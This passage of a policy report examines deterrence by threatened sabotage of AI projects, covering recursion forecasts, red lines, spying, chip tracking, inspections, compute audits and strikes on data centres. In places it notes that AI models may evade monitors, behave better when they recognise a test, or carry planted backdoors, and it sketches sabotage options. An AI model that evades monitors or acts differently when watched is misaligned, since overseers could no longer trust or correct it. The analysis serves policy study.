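METR's findings led the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, to shorten its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. This is close to 2 to the power of 0.8, one way to credit AI with 80% of a doubling. They stress that speeding up overall progress this much is a far bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive.

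All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. A company that reached it could start a recursion, but it could also keep its human staff. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

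The change was abrupt. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly moved. At the time, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Under his assumptions, their model put the chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November at under 4%.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods to reach the new forecast. If AI's research judgement keeps improving at its recent rate, a superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2027. Anthropic's automation levels suggest late 2027, and its employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work suggest mid-2028. None of these three estimates allows for AI accelerating progress further, so the dates could be too late. But Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest single source of evidence,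 and the low end of METR's range shows almost no acceleration to extrapolate. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a serious possibility that a government should plan for, though the date is quite uncertain.

A red line at full autonomy would also forbid something the industry plans to do. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in 2025 that most leading AI companies were planning for a recursion. They quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI that helps build smarter AI could turn a temporary lead into a durable one. By September 2026 Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down, partly because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors.

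### How much time the line would leave

Abecassis worries that a recursion could finish before a rival detects it and responds. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt the recursion. They describe him as fearing a recursion that lasts days or weeks, though he gives no figure.

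The AI Futures Project's work suggests that the recursion is more likely to take months than years. *AI 2027* described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. By February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Both periods begin when AI automates coding, which comes before it automates research as a whole, so the recursion itself would take less time.

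The November update also includes a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year. The model assumes that better software can keep accelerating progress without more chips. Lifland and colleagues infer that a superhuman AI researcher would then have to arrive in 2027, which leaves less than a year for everything that follows.

Whether a few months is enough depends on how long a rival takes to notice the recursion, agree on a response and carry it out. If research runs ten times as fast as before, a rival that takes three months to act allows the project two and a half years of progress at the old rate. At today's 1.7-fold speedup, the same delay allows about five months of progress.

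Hendrycks and Khoja's argument requires fully automated AI research to advance fast enough to threaten other states but slowly enough for them to interrupt it. In the same essay, they write that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" it starts research at machine speed. A tenfold speedup that lasts a year could meet both requirements. A speedup that produces superintelligence in six weeks would frighten other states more, but their threat to respond would be much less credible because they would have so little time to act.

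Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction say that if fully automated AI research turns out to be too close to superintelligence, states could agree on earlier red lines and enforce them with inspections. That is a reasonable answer, but earlier red lines would lose the appeal of the original one, which singled out one unusual activity and left ordinary AI development alone.

### Putting the line into words

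Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no single event comparable to a missile launch. If the United States moves towards superintelligence in small steps, China has no obvious point at which to act. Strategists call this salami slicing, because each step is too small to justify a war. Abecassis makes the same objection and expects the speedup AI gives researchers to increase smoothly.

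It is hard to settle whether someone has crossed a line of this kind, even when the line is defined by a number. Anthropic's own safety rules, for example, include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches it when overall progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than growth in compute or some other input.

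Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speedup from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less definite in a private version. Its best guess there was slightly under two, which it suspected was too high, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

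METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the unredacted report, thinks the company has already met it.

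These people were largely cooperating, and several had access to the company's private data. Two hostile governments would have less information and more reason to slant their estimates. The state doing the research would claim 1.9 and its rival 2.1, and neither could prove the other wrong.

### Whether a vague threat can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that people obey laws that depend on words such as "reasonable". They accept that some terms have too little meaning to be useful, and would not base a threat on "AGI".

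Vagueness does help against salami slicing. A state that knows exactly where the line is can safely go right up to it, but if the line is uncertain, every small step risks crossing it. The comparisons to cyberattacks and to legal standards of reasonableness are weaker than they look, though. A hacker who shuts down a power grid knows that this is an attack, even if the size of the response is unclear, while a company that releases a better programming model may have no idea that a foreign government regards it as a step towards war. Courts settle disagreements about what is reasonable, but the United States and China have no court that both would obey on this question.

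Hendrycks and Khoja propose that governments reduce the uncertainty by continually discussing which developments they would find intolerable. If talking fails, they say, a state can use a mild act of sabotage to signal that the other side has gone too far. They think threats of sabotage could be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence, because tying the most severe responses to recursion would push that state towards less dangerous methods.

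Sabotage can serve as a warning only if the victim recognises it as sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several attacks because they are hard to recognise. Training runs often give disappointing results without any sabotage, so an engineer may blame a failed run on bad luck and start it again. To send a warning, the saboteur would have to leave evidence or admit what it had done, which would give up the deniability that makes covert attacks less likely to start a wider conflict.

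### Whether full autonomy is still a distinct step

The distinction between AI-assisted and fully autonomous research held through 2026, at least formally. Anthropic rated none of the work it measured as fully autonomous, and a supervised AI is easier to correct than an unsupervised one. A government that mainly fears losing control still has reason to insist that the research involve people who can stop it.

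This trigger is much less useful to a government that fears a rival's dominance. If METR is right, AI had already nearly doubled one company's pace of progress while people remained involved throughout. Most of the competitive advantage could arrive before research is fully automated.

The final step might also be very small. A company whose AI already leads most of its research could make that research autonomous by telling the supervisors to stop reviewing it, without buying a chip or training a new model. Some of this supervision is already limited. IT之家 reported that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its AI agents made in August 2026. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of the most serious go to people. People check more than this, because researchers also see their own agents' work as they use them. But two governments that agreed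 to ban fully autonomous research would have to decide whether reviewing 50 transcripts a week counts as human supervision.

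## What rival states can observe and verify

Anthropic has disclosed that about 50 of its flagged transcripts reach human reviewers each week. A government trying to enforce a ban on unsupervised AI research could not count on its rivals to disclose such information. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use both espionage, which a government can carry out alone, and verification through checks that the other side has agreed to.

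### Spying

Intelligence agencies don't need anyone's consent, so spying would come first. Hendrycks and colleagues think one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program, would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. An agency could then learn what engineers plan to train, which test results worried them and how much of their research they hand over to AI. Anthropic used its own Slack messages and work records to measure how much research Claude does, so a spy who stole them could attempt the same estimate.

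A rival state's estimate of an AI developer's progress would be rough. Even METR, with the company's help, could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only to within a wide range. A spy has only fragments of information and cannot ask an employee to explain them. David Abecassis of MIRI says that a foreign agency would also have to interpret what developers think of their own models, and the developers are often unsure themselves.

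In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a state afraid of sabotage might also spread false evidence that its AI is less advanced than it is. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits.

Arnold also thinks China can monitor American AI projects more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, and he calls their security shockingly lax. Chinese companies must help their government whenever it asks, and that government faces few limits when it hunts for spies at home. Some Chinese companies release their models openly, which lets American agencies download and test them. Even so, China would probably have the better view, and it might know which American project to threaten before the United States had identified a Chinese one.

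Espionage can itself cause a confrontation. A spy who breaks in to read test results may also be able to copy the model weights, and Arnold sees only a fine line between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing its secrets to get ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* ranks espionage as the mildest step on its escalation ladder and counts stealing weights as part of the next step, covert sabotage. A company that finds an intruder in its network may not know whether it is dealing with espionage or sabotage.

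### Satellites and electricity

Large data centres are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too big and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared sites easily. An analyst can use the size of the buildings, the cooling equipment and the electricity supply to estimate how many chips a site could run, and can watch the site grow from month to month.

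Pictures of a data center do not show what its chips are doing. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next. Arnold imagines American analysts watching China stockpile high-end chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Analysts could also miss a powerful new model architecture because it required no new buildings.

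A satellite's ability to find a dangerous AI project depends on how much compute the project needs. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies used for training in 2024, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a threshold in some regulation, would occupy about 32,000 of these chips for three months and draw roughly 45 megawatts, including cooling. A run a tenth as large would need about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts over the same period, which is small enough to escape notice in an ordinary commercial data centre. Newer chips do the same work with less space and power.

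A fully automated research programme would be easier to find than a single training run, because it would need far more chips to run thousands of AI researchers and their experiments. But from above, its data centres would look much like those of a busy chatbot service.

### Chip tracking

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to know where every high-end AI chip is. A seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officers would visit buyers, tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still there, and inspectors would confirm that owners had scrapped the chips they reported as obsolete.

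The chips could also help verify their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second cannot have come from more than 150 kilometres away. Timings from several servers narrow the position to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a chip could also switch itself off in the wrong country, stop working unless its permission was regularly renewed, or block connections to chips not on an approved list.

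Knowing that a chip is in the right country does not reveal what it is computing. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose chips that can train models only with explicit authorisation, which would give an observer more information. But an AI that does research runs in much the same way as an AI that answers customers, so a limit on training would not restrict a large part of an intelligence recursion.

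Chip tracking would also help the United States more than China. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so the US government can require those chips to report to it. China has no such power over chips in the United States, although chips designed by Chinese companies would not report to the US government. Hendrycks and colleagues propose these measures mainly to stop smuggling to terrorists and small hostile states, and they do not expect perfect security from them. Superpowers could track each other's chips this way only if each accepted tracking on the chips it makes.

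### Inspections and AI inspectors

Someone has to go inside a data centre to learn what it is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues take as their model the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. But an inspector in a data centre would see far more than a pilot does. An inspector who checks a company's code may learn how to build a better model and would keep that knowledge after the inspection.

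Hendrycks and colleagues propose sending an AI to inspect the facility, an idea they call "speculative but increasingly plausible". It would read the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was complying, for example by not creating new destabilising models. The host could then erase the inspector, along with everything else it had learned.

The visiting state would worry that the host had tampered with such an inspector or shown it a false copy of the code, while the host would worry that it contained a hidden way to send secrets back. The two states could ease these worries by building a simple program together, but a simple program could not judge frontier AI research. A more capable AI could, but both governments would have to trust it to report honestly without being able to check its answer. If they knew how to guarantee an AI's honesty, they would have much less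 reason to fear losing control of AI.

The tools did not exist when Arnold wrote in August 2025, and he objected that they might arrive only after AI had passed critical thresholds.

### Whether compute still tracks capability

Satellite images and chip records show how much hardware a rival has, so they reveal its progress only if capability rises with hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues call compute the most robust tracker of AI capabilities. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between the compute behind a model and its benchmark scores, and note that the underlying pattern has held as compute grew by fifteen orders of magnitude.

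A correlation between compute and capability over a huge range is little help in comparing two models close together within it. Age and height correlate strongly in a sample that runs from babies to adults, but age does not show which of two thirty-year-olds is taller. A government watching a rival has to compare frontier projects, which may differ in compute by a factor of only two or three, and better methods can outweigh that difference.

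Arnold similarly thinks that new algorithms, new architectures and more efficient learning from data could matter as much as the chips and data centres that outsiders count. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025 after using much less money and infrastructure than American companies needed for their frontier models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

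Evidence from late 2026 supports him. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally guessed too high, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still considered compute an important foundation. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ operations as a starting threshold for regulation in California. Since June it has recommended a threshold ten times lower.

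The disclosure alarmed some people who want an international agreement. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it bad news for any plan that relies on monitoring compute. One such plan, Plan A, assumed that states could safely publish advances in algorithms because someone would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, a covert project becomes easier. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covered only "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have used more compute. He also argued that if new methods are three times as efficient, a model that used to need 3 × 10²⁶ operations still needs 10²⁶.

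Nesov's reply is correct but incomplete. Compute still limits who can build a frontier model, and counting chips can rule out most countries. But the amount of compute required keeps falling, so a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years.

Developers have begun to publish a more direct measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower figure is better. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the figures for 13 of the company's models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

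Satellites could not have detected that acceleration, which OpenAI measured on a private sample of its own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing the measurement gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

Loss is an incomplete measure too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Developers could also manipulate it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a very capable model that never produces the letter Z, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite and it would look useless. Auditors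 would catch that trick easily, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training algorithms and the data. Better measures of capability require deeper access to the company.

Testing released models is no substitute for that access. Anthropic's charts ended with three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that it had not released, so a rival that tested only public models would have missed them. The November model was clearly ahead of the best public one, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

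### Recognising the moment

An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, compares detecting superintelligence with detecting the first Soviet atomic test. British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive particles from the explosion on paper filters, but some senior American officials refused to believe that their monopoly was over until they saw further evidence. The essay expects no comparable way to detect superintelligence. Neither side is likely to have intelligence reports that show when AI has begun to improve itself, and people may take a long time to accept that a system is superintelligent.

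The filters detected a bomb that already worked, but under MAIM a state has to recognise a project before it succeeds, on weaker evidence. Arnold, like Abecassis, fears that a laboratory could use a breakthrough, or lose control of it, before its rivals clearly understood what was happening. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps considers a long period of ambiguity before AGI the main danger, and suggests that a faster race in the open might be more stable.

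Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, since a frightened government might attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a state that has prepared sabotage and announced what would trigger it is more likely to act on a mistaken report.

### The circularity charge

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that a state able to seriously damage a rival's AI project use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that it doesn't have to rely on spying alone to decide whether an attack is justified.

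Abecassis considers it circular to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. A threat to sabotage any project that crosses a red line works only if the state making it can detect the crossing, which may itself require inspections. The only way out he sees is to threaten targets the state can already find, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. He thinks that this would be unprecedented, that states would resist it as blackmail, and that any transparency they conceded under such pressure would need very close checking.

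Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can begin with what each state can do alone and later develop into international verification. Intelligence agencies already spy on their rivals' technology. States will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, but fear of sabotage would give them one.

When a state needs only crude information about a rival's project, it can press for inspections without already knowing what is happening inside. Spies and satellites can give it enough reason to suspect a particular site, and it can then threaten to disrupt the site unless inspectors are allowed in. It can easily see whether the rival admits them. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that a rival that fortifies its project and dismisses demands for transparency will give other states "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

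But a state with a harmless project may also refuse inspections, because inspectors could steal trade secrets or map the site for a later attack. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed Iraq was obstructing weapons inspectors, and afterwards found no stockpiles. A government that threatens to punish refusal must be willing to attack projects that may not be dangerous. This is close to the solution Abecassis described and distrusted.

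Fear of sabotage also gives states a motive to hide their work. Karl Mueller, writing in the same RAND collection as Kreps, lists both concealing facilities and reassuring the rival through transparency among the ways to avert an attack on an AGI project. A government with nothing alarming to show can make itself safer by opening its data centres, but inspections need to reach the governments that are close to superintelligence and expect to win, and these have more reason to conceal their work.

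Hendrycks and colleagues rejected a moratorium partly because nobody could verify one, but the more stable versions of MAIM need similar verification. They argue that the threat of force would persuade states to set up that verification, whereas a voluntary moratorium carries no such threat. This argument is coherent but depends on a prediction about how frightened governments behave. Spying and coercion could plausibly reveal where the large projects are. Inspectors would need repeated access and honest records to learn what researchers are doing inside them, and a government under threat could withhold either while appearing to cooperate.

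### What inspections cost the inspected

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to accept three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so some inspections were necessary, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could live with, not figures from technical experts. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the one kind that required intrusive inspection.

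An AI agreement could end up counting chips and leaving out the research that people do with them. Daley examines a modest agreement that would require the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Laboratories and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would reduce surprise without limiting what either side could build.

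Even this would be hard to sustain. Daley draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance also reveals weaknesses an enemy could exploit. He thinks AI makes this trade-off worse, because inspectors with better AI can detect more violations but also infer more secrets from the same records. He adds that a leading state that expects a lasting monopoly has no reason to join an agreement, since giving warning would weaken its advantage.

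MAIM makes disclosing weaknesses even more sensitive. A map of a data centre's cooling and power systems would help an inspector estimate its capacity, but it would also help a saboteur shut it down. Hendrycks and colleagues can accept this because they want projects to remain vulnerable, but the government that owns the data centre may not.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons depend on a narrow set of visible facilities, but military and civilian AI are often the same systems, so inspecting them means looking into a country's military and economic secrets together. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example with separate hardware, watermarks or particular safety protocols. Companies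 would join to keep access to markets and government contracts.

The cartel would help states that fear an AI weapon, but it is less useful against the dangers that motivate MAIM. A commercial laboratory could start an intelligence recursion on civilian hardware, with no military purpose, and still give its country a dominant lead or lose control of the result.

### Audits of compute in 2026

Some researchers now focus on how a company uses its chips rather than how many it has. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that every AI company log the chip-hours and purpose of each computing job, and that an independent auditor check the log. The public would then see how much compute goes into making AI more capable and how much into serving customers or safety research. In a slowdown, companies would shift chips from making AI more capable to the other uses.

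This addresses a weakness of satellite images, which cannot show whether compute is used for research or for a chatbot service. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they think further measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company with a 15% cap on capabilities research could really be using 21%. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research, which is difficult when a better programming model helps with everything.

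Their proposal concerns companies that a government can compel. Verification between governments was at an earlier stage in late 2026. By September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and to open a channel for incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A government could use the channel to warn of an accident, but it would decide for itself whether to send the warning. On 24 November, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues 2026), which draws on earlier cooperation between the two countries to explore what they could and could not verify.

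### Telling a careful project from a reckless one

A government could know exactly how capable a rival's project was and still not know whether the developers could keep control of it. Two data centres could hold the same chips and train models to the same loss but have different safeguards. At one, people might review important decisions, monitors might check for deception and engineers might be able to stop the system at any moment. At the other, managers might have turned the monitors off because they slowed the work down. Satellite images would not show this difference.

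Some evidence about safety reaches outsiders. Anyone can test a public model for deception or disobedience and form an opinion of its developer's skill. But the models companies keep for internal use may behave differently, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

Compute audits would reveal a little more. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) imagine a company that devotes 64% of its compute to making AI more capable, 4% to safeguard programs and 4% to other research, including safety. After a slowdown, safeguards and other research get 11% each. A rival could take this as a sign that the company was becoming more careful, but it would not learn whether the safeguards worked, because a company can devote a lot of compute to monitors that its AI has learned to evade.

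Inside access is the closest thing to a real check. Besides the index of AI-led research, Anthropic proposes to measure how well it oversees its AI agents. It also plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR's review of Anthropic's July models, which drew on confidential evidence, assessed their danger as well as their capability. But METR is an American nonprofit working with an American company's permission, so China would probably want its own experts inside the company, and the US government would probably refuse.

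The AI inspector in *Superintelligence Strategy* would not settle whether a project is careful or reckless. It would check whether a facility was keeping to declared limits or building new destabilising models, but a careful project might be building such models too. The inspector would also have to judge whether the safeguards would hold for later generations of AI, which developers cannot yet do reliably for their own systems. Inspectors could prove recklessness more easily than care. They could see that nobody reads the monitors' alerts, for example, but even if a full team read every alert, the AI could still be hiding something.

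In the earlier example, sabotage lowers the attacker's payoff by 30, and its benefit depends partly on p, the chance that the rival loses control of its AI. Suppose p is 5% for a careful project and 35% for a reckless one, and the attacker thinks the rival's project is equally likely to be either.

| What the rival government knows | p | Expected benefit of sabotage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
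| The project is careful | 5% | 23 | Hold back |
| The project is reckless | 35% | 41 | Attack |
| Only how capable the project is | 20% on average | 32 | Attack |

A government that cannot see a rival's safeguards will attack a careful project as readily as a reckless one. The careful state has then slowed its research without gaining any protection from sabotage. It would do better to spend the money for safeguards on faster research or on fortifying its data centre. The threat of sabotage, though justified partly by the danger of losing control of AI, would then give states no extra reason to guard against that danger.

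An imperfect inspection could change this. With these numbers, the rival would not attack a project that passes as long as a reckless project is less than about 64% as likely to pass as a careful one. A test that passed 90% of careful projects and 50% of reckless ones would meet this modest standard, but the rival has to believe that the host has not rigged the test.

A state could try to prove that it is being careful with AI without revealing its research. For example, it might keep its training methods secret but let foreign experts try to get forbidden actions past its monitors. The experts would learn which attempts worked, and that information would also be useful to a government planning covert sabotage.

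## What sabotage could stop and what it could not

Experts who probe a rival's monitors may learn how to evade them, but evading them does not stop an AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a threatened state to start with mild interference and turn to harsher measures if that fails. Their example escalation ladder has five steps. The last column below is an inference about what the victim would lose at each step.

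| Step | Examples | What the victim loses |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings | Secrecy |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often, stealing model weights | Working time, or sole possession of a model |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data centre or its power plant, deleting code | Working time, and any code without a backup |
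| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant | Buildings and chips |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | Much more than the AI project |

Delaney considers even harsher measures, including the assassination of leading AI researchers. The most extreme is a nuclear explosion high above the United States. Its electromagnetic pulse would damage power grids and electronics across the continent and could set AI back by years. He thinks China is much less likely to use the harsher measures than the milder ones. Even a conventional strike would be hard to keep limited, because the United States probably could not tell whether an incoming long-range missile carried a nuclear warhead.

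### Why projects are hard to protect

Frontier AI depends on huge data centres, and nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. A state could build its data centre deep underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, adding several years. The cost would rise to several hundred billion dollars, leaving less money for chips. Engineers would also have to cool the world's largest supercomputer underground, and they could hardly enlarge the site if the project later needed ten times as many chips.

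Rivals could sabotage the bunker during construction, or threaten other targets to stop the project before it opened. Once it was running, the rock and concrete would not protect it from hackers or disloyal employees.

Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Much of that hardware comes from Taiwan. A blockade would stop a project from growing, but the chips it already had would keep running.

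The argument about cost assumes that the state has to bury an enormous supercomputer. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models needed little compute weakens this assumption. Burying the roughly 45 megawatts of equipment for a run of 10²⁶ operations would be a large engineering job, but far smaller than the one in the paper. An intelligence recursion would need many more chips to run its AI researchers and their experiments, so it seems a state could protect the training of a single model well before it could protect an automated research programme.

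### Why sabotage may only cause delay

David Abecassis of MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a determined rival. Developers follow a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference long before the run ends. They also save copies of the model as they go, so if an attack spoils the run, they can resume from the last good copy.

An attack on the hardware would have to reach a large share of it. Different organisations operate the chips, and the chips vary, so one piece of malicious software may not work on all of them. Operators who noticed the attack could cut the power before it spread. Abecassis thinks it would also be hard to hit enough of the hardware with missiles and drones.

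Both sides of the debate cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a model for covert sabotage. Abecassis cites an estimate that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. If an attack destroyed 11% of the chips in a three-month training run and the rest took over their work smoothly, the run would finish about 11 days late. This report's simple calculation may understate the delay, because engineers who don't know why their machines are failing might stop the run until they find out.

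Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that states with strong cyber forces have carried out few cyberattacks with severe effects, even in wartime. They also point out that attacks on data centres would not stop researchers from finding more efficient algorithms, manufacturers from improving chips, or developers from learning to spread training across several sites. Eventually, a project may not need a large data centre to surpass today's most advanced AI.

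Abecassis has also watched people act out such a conflict in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players take the roles of governments and companies. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He calls this a limited sample, and a game cannot measure how much damage an attack would do, because somebody has to decide that for the players. The exercises are better evidence of how people respond to sabotage, and these players responded by continuing their projects.

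Delaney counters that compute is still concentrated enough to be fairly easy to destroy, and that defending it would take so much time and money that China might catch up in the meantime. Delaney also argues that a saboteur could plant hidden malicious behaviour in a model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use its AI for military purposes, where it would need it most if it wanted dominance. Restoring a saved copy would not help much if nobody knew which copies were clean.

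### Attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight fires caused more damage in some places. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported problems with about 60 of Amazon's cloud services in the region. Kahn (2026) described outages in banking and payments.

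The strikes on Amazon's data centers did lasting damage. In mid-September the company announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Yet most customers had resumed work in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach.

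These results support part of each side's argument. Iran put large facilities out of action for more than six months with drones, without needing hypersonic missiles. But customers with copies elsewhere recovered, and an AI developer with copies of its model elsewhere would also keep the model, though it would lose the chips. Amazon, which planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, could absorb the damage to three sites. A developer with most of its compute in one place would suffer much more, especially if it had to compete with everyone else for replacement chips.

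Iran's strikes on Amazon's cloud sites provide little evidence about deterrence, because the sites had no known role in training frontier AI and Iran attacked them during a war. Its Revolutionary Guard said it had chosen Amazon because the company supported the American military.

*Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) also describes strikes on data centres in Russia and Ukraine. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports that a data centre in the Russian city of Vladimir was hit during a drone attack, the third strike on a site belonging to the technology company Yandex.

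Because of the Gulf strikes, the UAE is now considering underground data centres, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* in Tom's Hardware. This should worry supporters of MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their AI projects, but a government that has seen drones disable its data centres has reason to build bunkers, whatever it thinks about superintelligence.

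### When delay is too weak a threat

A state would have little reason to start a project that sabotage was certain to stop, but if sabotage only delays the project, a state that hopes to dominate the world may accept the delay. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also object that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it loses little more by defying the threat than by complying.

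In the two-state game described earlier, with a 5% risk of losing control, sabotage that merely cancelled the project 40% of the time was too weak to make holding back, worth 0, the better choice. This report's own extension of that example shows what more reliable sabotage would change:

| Chance that sabotage cancels the project | Value of racing before costs | Cost needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
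| 40% | 2.7 | More than 2.7 |
| 90% | 0.45 | More than 0.45 |
| 100% | 0 | Any cost at all |

If a state expects sabotage to make its AI project fail nine times out of ten, the money it would waste might be enough to deter it. If sabotage works only 40% of the time, the state must stand to lose six times as much, and the saboteur probably has to impose some of that loss by threatening things other than the project.

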